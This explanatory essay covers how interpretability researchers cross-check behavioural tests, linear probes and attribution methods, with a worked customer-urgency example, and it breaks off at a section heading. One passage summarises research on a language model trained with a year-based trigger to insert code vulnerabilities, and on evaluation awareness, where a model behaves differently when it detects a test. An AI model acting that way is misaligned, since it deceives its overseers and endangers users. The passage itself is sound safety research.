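# Validating AI interpretability methods by cross-checking behavioural tests, probes and attribution methods

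## What the three kinds of method measure, and why none is the standard

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained model arrives at its outputs. These models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic that turn an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a score or the next word. Engineers choose the network's structure and training procedure, but training sets the constants inside it, often billions of them, with no record of what each one does. Researchers therefore try to find out what information a trained model represents and which of that information it uses to reach an answer.

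Much of this work relies on three kinds of method. A behavioural test changes the model's input and records how the output changes, without looking inside the model. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. None of these methods is guaranteed to be correct, so researchers often cross-check them by comparing their results on the same claim about the same model, without assuming that any of them is right. The value of a cross-check depends on what each method measures.

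### One claim, tested three ways

A company might use a language model to give each incoming customer message an urgency score between 0 and 1, so that staff see the highest-scoring messages first. Someone at the company might suspect that the model represents the writer's anger and uses it to set the score. If so, staff could see a message from a furious customer with a late parcel before one from a polite customer who has just lost access to a bank account.

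For a behavioural test, the company writes messages in pairs that differ in anger and keep the request fixed. One version opens "I am furious with you", the other "I am writing to you", and both go on: "You charged my card twice. Please refund one payment." Writing f(x) for the urgency score of message x, the result is the average over all pairs of

f(angry version) − f(calm version).

The hard part is writing the pairs. An angry version that ended with "now" would add a deadline as well as anger, and the score might rise because of the deadline. The deadline would then be a confound, a property that varies with the one under study and that a researcher can mistake for it.

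*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the field, defines the behavioural approach more broadly, as the study of a model through pairs of inputs and outputs (x, f(x)) from a finite test set. This includes ordinary benchmarks, where nobody varies one property at a time. Early behavioural tests checked whether language models had learned grammar. Current ones cover exam knowledge, mathematics, coding, flattery of users and resistance to attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. They need only the model's outputs, so they run quickly and use few resources.

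For a probe, staff first label some thousands of messages as angry or calm. Researchers run the model on each message, save the activations h at one layer, and fit

ŷ = σ(w·h + b),

where w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ squashes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The output ŷ is the estimated probability that the message is angry, and the researchers compare it with the labels on messages they kept out of the fitting. A probe of this form is linear, meaning that it divides the space of activations with a single flat boundary. The urgency score appears nowhere in the procedure. The probe would come out exactly the same if someone deleted every layer of the model after the one under study.

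Attribution starts from a single message and its score. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and the simplest attribution methods work with the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the urgency score changes when one of those numbers, xᵢ, changes slightly. Gradient times input is

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ,

and adding up φᵢ over the numbers that belong to a word gives that word's score. Users usually see the result as a heat map, perhaps with "furious" glowing. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a replacement value x′ (what stands in for a missing input, often all zeros; papers call it a baseline) to the real input, and multiplies the average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. SHAP treats the parts of the input as players in a cooperative game and gives each part its average effect on the output as it joins the others in every possible order, with replacement values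 standing in for the parts that have not yet joined.

### What each number estimates

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the statistical term "estimand" for the exact quantity a method aims to estimate, which would answer the question if it could be computed perfectly. They sort estimands using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal reasoning. Associations are on the lowest rung (does A go along with B?), interventions on the next (does changing A change B?), and counterfactuals at the top (would B have come out differently in this one case?). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

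Paired messages are interventions on the input. They estimate the output the model gives when the experimenter sets the message, written p(y | do(x = x′)) in Pearl's notation. A positive result supports the causal claim that angrier wording raises the urgency score on messages like these. That claim is only about wording, since a model that counted insults, or reacted to the single word "furious", would produce the same result without representing anger in any richer sense.

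A probe measures decodability, meaning whether a boundary of the permitted kind separates the activations of angry messages from those of calm ones. Joshi and colleagues discuss a similar hypothetical case, a linear classifier that predicts sentiment from a model's twelfth layer with 92% accuracy. They accept the conclusion "sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12" but reject "the model represents sentiment at layer 12", because the information may be present without the model using it. Barez and colleagues are more lenient. They accept probes as evidence that a property "is encoded" and object only to the further claim that "the model uses it". The disagreement is mostly about words, but the company's claim begins with "the model represents anger", so the intended sense of "represents" has to be settled. Both papers agree that a plain probe can't show whether the model uses the information.

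A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent. Suppose a model represents anger by switching on exactly one of two activations. No flat boundary correctly classifies all four combinations of on and off, so a linear probe fails to detect anger even though later layers can easily combine the two activations to recover it.

An attribution method estimates a local contribution, which is how much one part of a message added to that message's score, relative to some replacement value. Joshi and colleagues put attribution on the lowest rung, next to probing. That placement is debatable, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small change to the input, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, describes the usual form of SHAP as a hard intervention on the input. Still, slightly changing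 the numbers that represent "furious" does not produce a message that anyone could send. The company cannot tell from a high attribution score for the word what would have happened to the flag if the customer had written politely.

Some toy models show how much the three numbers can differ. In each, a is 1 for an angry message and 0 for a calm one, d is 1 if the message states a deadline, and the activations hold both values. The behavioural column gives the change in urgency when a goes from 0 to 1 and the message states a deadline. The last column gives gradient times input for a, evaluated at an angry message with a deadline.

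| Urgency score | Behavioural test | Linear probe for anger | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0 | perfect | 0 |
| min(1, 2a) | 1 | perfect | 0 |
| a × d | 1 | perfect | 1 |
| d + a² − a | 0 | perfect | 1 |

The probe column is the same in every row because the activations hold a, whatever the rest of the model does with it. With min(1, 2a), the score is already at its maximum when a = 1, so a slight change in a has no effect and the gradient is zero, yet removing the anger entirely drops the score from 1 to 0. This is called saturation, and integrated gradients corrects for it here because the gradient is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, which averages to 1. The formula d + a² − a is contrived. Its output dips between calm and angry and then returns to its starting value, so the slope at the end point does not measure the difference in output between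 the two messages, which is zero.

The product a × d also shows that credit depends on the replacement values, a point Sarpong and Commey make with the same formula. If the replacement values for anger and deadline are both zero, integrated gradients gives each a credit of ½. If the replacement keeps the anger and removes only the deadline, the deadline gets all the credit. Both answers are correct, for different comparisons. Gradient times input gives each a credit of 1, so the credits add up to 2 although the score is 1. The survey concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a heat map reported without its replacement value is incomplete.

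The same kind of mismatch occurs in real models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 internal features of a model, which were patterns that a second network had extracted from its activations rather than words of the input. It then pushed each feature up or down to see how the output changed. In the linear half of the study, SHAP and gradient-based scores correlated at 0.256 with how much a feature mattered, but at −0.054, indistinguishable from zero, with the direction of its effect. The weights of a linear probe correlated with direction at 0.410. These correlations are modest and come from one study, but they suggest that a score can track the importance of features without tracking the direction of their effects.

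Published claims often don't make these distinctions clear. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half (53.5%, or 47% on a more lenient count) could be read as claiming more than the method supports. The classification relied on language models as annotators, and their agreement was only moderate, so the exact share deserves little weight.

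### The missing answer key

Staff can check the urgency flags by reading each message, deciding whether it needed a quick reply, and counting the model's mistakes, but they have no such answer key for the claim about anger. That claim has to be judged on its faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that faithfulness is hard to validate because the model's logic is inaccessible to humans. Anyone who holds the model can print every activation, but the printout has no entry labelled anger, and any procedure that picks one out is itself an interpretability method that needs validation.

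An explanation that looks right to people can still be false. A heat map that highlights "furious" seems plausible because a human reader would have noticed that word too, but this doesn't show that the model relied on it. Researchers once assumed that attention weights, which some language models compute as they combine information from different words, showed which words mattered. Critics then noted that earlier layers had already mixed the words together, so a large weight at one position need not mean that the word there was important. Importance scores computed after training have proved little more reliable, and Madsen and colleagues observe that measures described as faithful by their proponents disagree with one another. Krishna and colleagues, whose results Sarpong and Commey report, compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between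 explanations of the same prediction. When two rankings conflict, at most one can be the right answer to a given question, and the rankings alone don't show which.

More data of the same kind may not help either. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine an English-to-Spanish translation system whose training data includes only male doctors and no men who aren't doctors. One neuron switches on whenever the system chooses the masculine article "el". The neuron could stand for "doctor", in which case the system infers gender from profession and is biased, or for "male", in which case it is applying ordinary grammar. No sentence from that data can show which it is. The same problem applies to the urgency model. If every angry message in the company's archive also states a deadline, a probe trained on the archive to detect anger may be detecting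 deadlines instead. Researchers can train a model to have a known property and check a method's results against it, but that property is known only for that model, not for the one the company uses.

### Whether behaviour should be the judge

Behaviour is the obvious candidate for a standard, for good reasons. The model's activations affect customers and staff only through its flags. A behavioural test is also simpler, since it involves no classifier to fit and no replacement value to choose. And in practice researchers already tend to let behavioural results overrule the other methods. If an attribution method credits "furious" with most of the score, but rewriting the message calmly leaves the score unchanged, most people will doubt the attribution before they doubt the experiment.

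In 2025, Nanda and colleagues turned this attitude into a programme called pragmatic interpretability. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, researchers should choose tasks where success would advance their ultimate goals, and judge their methods by behaviour on those tasks instead of by internal measures. The programme addresses a real problem, since several popular internal measures had turned out to provide little evidence about what a model had learned.

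The reply is that different computations can produce the same behaviour on every input in a test, as Lee and colleagues and Barez and colleagues both point out. In the urgency example, one model responds to anger and another to capital letters. If all the angry test messages contain words in capitals and none of the calm ones do, both models can pass with identical scores, yet respond differently to an angry customer who writes in lower case. Joshi and colleagues raise the same objection to the pragmatists, arguing that success on a chosen task is informative only to the extent that it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail in the cases that matter.

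The company could catch the capital-letters problem by testing more messages, but this works less well when nobody knows which messages to add. In the best-known demonstration, which Barez and colleagues retell, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The model would appear well behaved on any test set in which the year is always 2023. Linear probes later distinguished almost perfectly between prompts that triggered the bad behaviour and prompts that did not, a task that requires only that the information be decodable. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the case shows that such models can exist but not how common they are. Barez and colleagues also raise a harder problem, evaluation awareness. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently,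 in which case more tests of the same kind would give the same result.

Two networks can compute the same output for every possible input and still do it in different ways. No number of behavioural tests can tell them apart. Nor can gradient times input or integrated gradients, because gradients with respect to the input depend only on the function from input to output. Sarpong and Commey list this property, implementation invariance, among the axioms that people want an attribution method to satisfy. Only a method that examines activations has a chance of detecting the difference. The difference doesn't matter to someone who cares only about outputs, at least until further training changes the model and the two networks stop behaving alike.

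So behavioural tests can settle only what the model outputs on the tested inputs and how those outputs change when particular wording changes. They cannot establish that the model represents anger. Finding no effect of anger is also weaker evidence against the claim that the model uses anger than it may seem. Suppose the urgency score is min(1, a + d), so that either anger (a) or a deadline (d) is enough for a flag. If every test message states a deadline, the test will find no effect of anger, even though anger alone would be enough to flag a message without a deadline.

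## What agreement between methods can show

Suppose the company runs all three methods on its urgency model and each supports the claim about anger. Most people would find the three results together far more convincing than any one of them, because it seems unlikely that such different procedures would all wrongly support the same claim. The philosopher Ian Hacking calls this the argument from coincidence in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. It is the main reason to cross-check methods, but it depends on premises that interpretability research doesn't always satisfy.

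### The argument from coincidence

Hacking's example is the small dots, called "dense bodies", that a low-powered electron microscope shows in blood platelets. They could be parts of the cell or artefacts of the microscope. Researchers fixed slices of platelets to a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, then photographed the same squares with an electron microscope and with a fluorescence microscope, which picks up light that a stained specimen re-emits. The dots appeared in the same places in both sets of photographs. The two instruments rely on almost unrelated physics, so Hacking argues that it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if both had produced the same false pattern. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to show that the dots were artefacts, but gave up the idea within five minutes of examining the photographs.

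The ecologist Richard Levins had earlier made a similar argument about mathematical models in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every model of an animal population simplifies, and it is often hard to tell whether a prediction comes from the biology or from one of the simplifications. Levins proposed studying one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways, and relying on the predictions they have in common.

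William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, generalised the idea in a 1981 essay that Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012) reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*. He calls a result robust if it stays the same across independent ways of reaching it. He points out that if m independent derivations each fail with probability p, all of them fail with probability pᵐ. Three independent methods that each fail 20% of the time would all fail in 0.8% of cases.

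Applied to the urgency model, the argument has four steps:

1. Several methods give the same answer to the same question.
2. Their errors are independent, meaning that once the truth is fixed, one method's mistake makes another's no more likely.
3. If the answer were wrong, such agreement would therefore be very unlikely.
4. So the answer is probably right.

### Where the argument can fail

The lettered grid guaranteed that both microscopes showed the same piece of the same cell. Interpretability researchers have no equivalent of the grid, and their methods often answer different questions. A plain probe provides almost no evidence about whether the model uses anger, so the company has two relevant results on that question instead of three. The behavioural test, in turn, is weak evidence about whether the model represents anger.

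Hacking also points out that nobody needed to know what the dense bodies were. Agreement between the microscopes showed that the cell had some structure there, but biochemistry was needed to identify it. The same limit applies to the urgency model. If every angry message in the archive states a deadline, three methods can agree because they have all found a real pattern in the model related to deadlines, and the claim about anger would still be false. Agreement is therefore better evidence against a fault in the methods than against a confound in the data.

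Independence is harder to establish than it looks. Wimsatt's example is a dispute in evolutionary biology about group selection, which is natural selection between groups of organisms instead of between individuals. By the late 1970s biologists had built twelve mathematical models of it, and almost all implied that it should rarely matter in nature. By Levins's standard this was a robust result. Then M. J. Wade ran laboratory experiments on flour beetles and found that group selection could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction. He re-examined the twelve models and found five recurring assumptions. Every model contained at least three of them, and five models contained all five. Wimsatt considers all five biologically unrealistic, and each one on its own made group selection look weaker than it is. Both sympathisers and sceptics had built the models, but their errors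 were still not independent.

Hacking could argue that his instruments were independent because they relied on different physics. The equivalent argument for interpretability methods is weaker. A probe and an attribution method calculate different things, but researchers often run both on the same messages, with the same idea of which messages count as angry. Either overlap can give the methods a shared bias, and methods can come to share a bias in other ways too.

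The more detail two methods agree on, the less likely it is that they agree by chance. Hacking's photographs matched dot for dot, which would be very unlikely by chance. Two attribution methods that ranked five words at random would produce the same ranking once in 120 tries on average, whereas two methods that can only return yes or no will often agree by chance. Chance agreement also becomes more likely when a researcher can choose which method to report. Suppose a researcher has six attribution methods, and each supports a false claim 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one supports the claim is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. A match with the probe is therefore weak evidence if the researcher tried all six and reported only the one that matched.

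Even a very unlikely agreement between methods does not by itself make a claim probable, because that also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand. Even Hacking, who is very confident in microscopes, says that agreement gives excellent but not conclusive reason to believe that a structure exists.

### When more agreement means less confidence

Some numbers make the roles of prior plausibility and independence clearer. Say that the claim about anger has a prior probability of 0.5, and that each method comes out positive in 80% of cases where such a claim is true and 20% of cases where it is false. If the errors are independent, the probability that the claim is true after n positive results out of n is

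0.8ⁿ / (0.8ⁿ + 0.2ⁿ).

For three methods this gives 0.512 / 0.520, or 0.985. The prior matters a lot. For a far-fetched claim with a prior of 0.01, the same three results would raise the probability to only 0.39.

Now suppose that in 10% of cases a confound makes every method come out positive, whether or not the claim is true. The probability becomes

(0.9 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.1),

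which for three methods is 0.5608 / 0.668, or 0.84. Adding more methods doesn't repair the loss:

| Methods, all positive | Claim true, if errors are independent | Claim true, with the possible confound | Confound present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

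The company is less sure of the claim after ten methods agree than it was after two. There are three possibilities: the claim is true and there is no confound, the claim is false and there is no confound, or there is a confound. The early positive results mostly count against the second possibility, under which each has a probability of only 0.2, and three or four of them almost rule it out. Each further positive result then favours a confound, which makes a positive result certain, over a true claim without a confound, which gives it a probability of 0.8. If there is a confound, the results contain no information about anger, so the company's confidence falls back towards the 0.5 it started with.

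A claim can therefore be more probable when one method comes out negative than when all of them come out positive. Nine positives out of ten rule out the all-or-nothing confound, which would have made all ten positive, and put the probability of the claim above 0.9999. That figure assumes a perfectly reliable confound, which is unrealistic, but the pattern also holds for a less reliable one. If the confound makes each method come out positive 95% of the time, the probability of the claim is 0.90 after nine positives out of ten and 0.72 after ten out of ten.

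This reversal doesn't affect the company, because it has only three methods. On the original numbers, the probability is 0.84 when all three are positive and 0.80 when two are. With four methods, it is 0.94 when three are positive but 0.82 when all four are. With a 10% chance of a confound, unanimous positive results can't raise the probability above 0.84, however many methods the company uses, and even a 1% chance keeps it below 0.98. The chance of a confound in a real interpretability study is hard to know.

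Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) published this result in *Too good to be true*. Their main case is the police line-up. Based on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then suppose that a few line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, so that witnesses pick him 90% of the time whether he is guilty or not. If one line-up in a hundred is biased, and the prior probability of guilt is 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. If one in ten thousand is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses and is lower with ten than with three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in the Talmud under which the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to condemn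 him.

Their model has only two states, a sound line-up or a badly biased one. They say that with a range of milder biases, the answer depends heavily on how common each degree of bias is. They also describe an important exception, in which the faulty procedure still discriminates a little between true and false cases. Confidence then falls at first but eventually climbs back towards certainty as results accumulate. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) derives a related paradox, in which an additional experimental result lowers the probability of the hypothesis.

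### Agreeing on the same case and differing on different ones

The ten positive results in the example are weak evidence because a confound would have produced them anyway. The company would learn more if the methods also gave negative results on messages where they should. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) builds this requirement into two criteria for explanations of AI models.

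They call the first explanatory robustness, and it compares different methods. Let z be one message together with its urgency score, and let A(z) and B(z) be the explanations that two methods produce for it. The methods should agree on the same case:

d(A(z), φ(B(z))) < ε.

Here φ converts B's output into the same form as A's, d measures the distance between two explanations, and ε is the largest difference that researchers will tolerate. The methods should also differ on different cases:

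d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) > γ ⇒ d(A(zᵢ), φ(B(zⱼ))) > ε′.

In words, if two cases are further apart than γ, then A's explanation of one should be clearly different from B's explanation of the other. Since two very different messages can sometimes deserve the same explanation, Schuster and Boge also offer a relaxed version, which requires only that such matches be rare:

Pr[d(A(zᵢ), φ(B(zⱼ))) < Δ | d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) > γ] < λ.

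Explanation method robustness, their other criterion, applies to each method on its own, and a method has to meet it before anyone compares it with others. Similar cases should get similar explanations, and different cases different ones:

d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) < η ⇒ d(A(zᵢ), A(zⱼ)) < δ,

d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) > η′ ⇒ d(A(zᵢ), A(zⱼ)) > δ′.

Both criteria also have versions for whole models, with two models f and f′ in place of two cases.

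The conditions about difference are important because they reveal failures that agreement and stability do not. Two attribution methods that always gave all the credit to the first word of a message would agree perfectly, and each would be perfectly stable, but they would explain two unlike messages in the same way. Real methods fail in this way too. Schuster and Boge cite a case from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which an image model made two radically different predictions and the heat maps for both looked almost the same.

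Applying the criteria takes judgement. Someone has to choose the tolerances, and loose ones will let almost any pair of methods pass. They also have to decide which cases count as similar. "Please cancel my order" and "Please don't cancel my order" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, which is why Schuster and Boge allow distances based on meaning. The methods must also have the same goal, which a probe and an attribution method often do not.

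A confound can also satisfy every condition. If two methods both respond to deadlines, their results will agree on each message, differ between messages with and without deadlines, and be stable. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not ensure correctness. They treat their criteria as necessary conditions and leave the question of how often explanations that meet them are correct to future experiments.

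### Regnault's thermometers

Physicists once had the same difficulty with temperature, as the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed to know the true temperature, which required a thermometer they could already trust. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault instead tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when they differed in details that shouldn't matter. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so Regnault preferred them. His test could rule out a type of thermometer but could not prove one correct, because every instrument of a type might be wrong by the same amount.

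The company can likewise fit the anger probe several times on different random samples of labelled messages and check whether the resulting probes classify new messages the same way. It can also run integrated gradients with a coarse and a fine approximation of the average and compare the results. Changing the replacement value would be a less fair test, because it also changes what the method measures.

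Keeping the model fixed is also important. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened when researchers retrained a model from different random starting points and measured its gender bias again. The results were consistent for older systems that assign each word a fixed list of numbers, but two studies found inconsistent results for BERT, a language model from 2018. This could mean that the measure is unreliable or that the retrained models really do differ in bias, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

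### Campbell and Fiske's table

Psychologists can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they have long had to validate one imperfect test against another. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait–multimethod matrix. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree, which they called convergent validity. Measures of different traits should correlate no more strongly than the traits themselves do, which they called discriminant validity (van der Wal and colleagues call it divergent validity).

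For the urgency model, the two traits could be the influence of anger and the influence of politeness on a message's score. In the rewriting test, staff remove the anger or the politeness from each message and record how far the score moves. For attribution, they add up the scores of the angry words or of the polite words. All four measures ignore the direction of the effect and record only its size. These correlations across messages are invented:

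| | Anger, rewriting | Politeness, rewriting | Anger, attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, rewriting | −0.20 | | |
| Anger, attribution | 0.55 | −0.15 | |
| Politeness, attribution | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The two methods seem to agree reasonably well, with correlations of 0.55 for anger and 0.50 for politeness. But the attribution scores for anger and politeness also correlate with each other, at 0.60. In the rewriting test, the two influences are slightly opposed, as one would expect, since few messages are both furious and polite. So the attribution scores probably also reflect something else, such as how sensitive the model's score is to any change in a given message. Psychologists call this a method effect. If the company had measured only anger, the correlation of 0.55 would have given it no reason to suspect a problem. With further assumptions, researchers can also use correlations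 like these to estimate the size of each method's error.

Wimsatt reports Campbell and Fiske's finding that very few of the properties proposed in the social sciences had much convergent and discriminant validity. In research on language models, van der Wal and colleagues note that many measures intended to capture the same social bias do not correlate positively with one another. They also describe how a measure of bias can turn out to measure ability. A small model that can't follow the test's instructions answers more or less at random, so it favours no group and appears less biased than a larger model that can follow them.

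The table reveals errors that affect a method's scores for every trait, but it is much less useful for finding an error that both methods make about anger alone. Suppose staff delete the deadlines when they rewrite angry messages calmly, and their list of angry words includes "now" and "immediately". Both anger scores will then rise and fall with the deadlines. The correlation of 0.55 will probably increase, and the figures for politeness may not change.

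## Checking probes against behaviour

Even a very accurate probe for anger doesn't show whether the urgency score depends on anger. To find out, researchers compare the probe with the model's behaviour, and they can start with either the probe or the behaviour.

### Starting from the probe or from the behaviour

A probe can supply predictions for a behavioural test. The company fits the probe on its archive and applies it to both versions of each new message pair. Some rewrites lower the probe's output much more than others, because the angry versions are not equally angry. If the model uses the information the probe detects, the urgency score should fall most for the pairs where the probe's output falls most. The company writes this prediction down before collecting the urgency scores, then correlates the changes in score with the changes in probe output. A strong correlation could still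 arise because the probe and the model both respond to rude words, so the company should also check whether a simple word-counting classifier, which has no access to the activations, predicts the changes in score equally well.

In the other direction, the company starts with a behavioural effect and tests whether anger is decodable where it could affect the score. A language model computes separate activations for each word at every layer. The activations at one word can draw on earlier words but not later ones, and the output usually comes from the last position in the text. If anger is decodable only at the word "furious" in the final layer, it can't affect the score, because no layers remain to carry it to the last position. If no probe can decode anger at the last position in any layer, either the model encodes it in a form these probes can't detect or the score depends on something else,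 such as capital letters.

Probes can also be checked against a model's errors. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a language model chose the wrong answer from several competing ones. A probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer on 74% of those trials, about 37 times the chance rate.

### Why decodable information can go unused

Much of what a probe finds is left over from the input. The words of a message largely determine whether it is angry, and the activations preserve much of the information about those words, so a probe can often detect the anger even if no later layer does. Training doesn't reliably erase information that the task doesn't need. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require.

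A probe can also decode a property from many more layers than those where it matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied a vision–language distinction in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. A probe for this distinction was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers, but changing the activations along one direction had its largest effect at layer 5.

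### Control tasks

There is a more basic possibility, which is that the probe has learned the task by itself. If the activations preserve the whole message, a complex enough probe with enough training data can learn to extract anything that the message determines. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes predicted the part of speech of English words, in 45 categories, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random category, which it kept in every sentence. ELMo had no way of encoding these categories, so a probe could predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its category. They defined

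selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 units memorises so well that its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

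The company could adapt the idea by giving each customer a random label, "angry" or "calm", and applying it to all of that customer's messages. A probe that learns these labels must recognise customers, and it may also have relied on customer identity in the real task, since some people complain often. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) dealt with a similar confound. Its probes predicted whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would succeed. Earlier states succeeded more often, so the control probes used labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes outperformed the controls in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 in AUC. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

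Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. A probe introduced in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74% on randomly assigned parts of speech, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe, since activations that distinguish words clearly also make random labels for those words easier to learn. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes other work that measures how complex a probe has to be, or how much training data it needs, to reach a given accuracy. These refinements clarify what the activations encode, but they don't test whether the model uses that information.

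### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting it from the model's activations and measuring the effect on word prediction. The deletion method, iterative nullspace projection, fits a linear probe for the property and removes the directions the probe relies on. It then fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats until a probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common class. For comparison, they removed an equal number of random directions. BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal, a high figure because the input in this experiment included the word itself.

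| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after deletion (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

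Probes detected the starts and ends of phrases with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but deleting this information from the model did not harm its performance. Deleting part-of-speech information greatly reduced performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with how much deleting a property reduced performance (p = 0.87), although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

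The result for grammatical relations is much less clear than its drop of 87 points suggests, because the deletion removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was nearly as damaging. Elazar and colleagues ran a second control, in which they gave the deleted labels back to the model and retrained its final stage. Word prediction recovered to at least 92% for the other five properties but only to 74% for grammatical relations, which means that deleting grammatical relations had destroyed other information too.

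The finding about phrases also depends on the set-up. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The effect is small, but it is in the opposite direction to the earlier finding.

A null result doesn't prove that a model ignores a property, because this procedure deletes only what a linear probe can detect, and later layers may recover information the probe missed. For the same reason, Elazar and colleagues' claim that a model cannot use information a probe fails to find is too strong. The procedure can also delete too much, but this is now easier to limit. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares the original procedure with two more precise ones. Mean projection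 removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activations and the average of the rest. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property.

### Intervening on one direction

Researchers now often intervene on a single direction, either to remove it or to add more of it. For the urgency model, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take the probe's weights w and scale them to length 1, which gives u = w/|w|.
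2. Run the model on a message up to the probe's layer. Replace the activations h with h − (u·h)u to remove the direction, or with h + αu to add an amount α of it.
3. Run the remaining layers and record how much the urgency score changes.
4. Repeat with many random directions and changes of equal size.

Removing a random direction is a poor control for removing the probe's direction, because most activations have only a small component along a random direction and so barely change. A fair comparison subtracts a random vector of the same length as the one removed along the probe's direction. Even then, activations vary a lot along some directions and little along others, so steps of equal length can differ greatly in how unusual they are. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used 100 control directions and tried both steps of equal length and steps of two standard deviations along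 each direction. Laubrock also included a positive control, the direction along which the model's own answers varied. This direction beat the equal-length controls in 21 of 25 tests, but the two-standard-deviation controls in only 16. Where even the positive control has no clear effect, a null result for the probe's direction is weak evidence that the model doesn't use that direction.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that solves Sudokus, mazes and visual puzzles. Linear probes could decode many features of the puzzles, but removing the probes' directions had about as much effect as removing random ones.

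### What the intervention inherits from the probe

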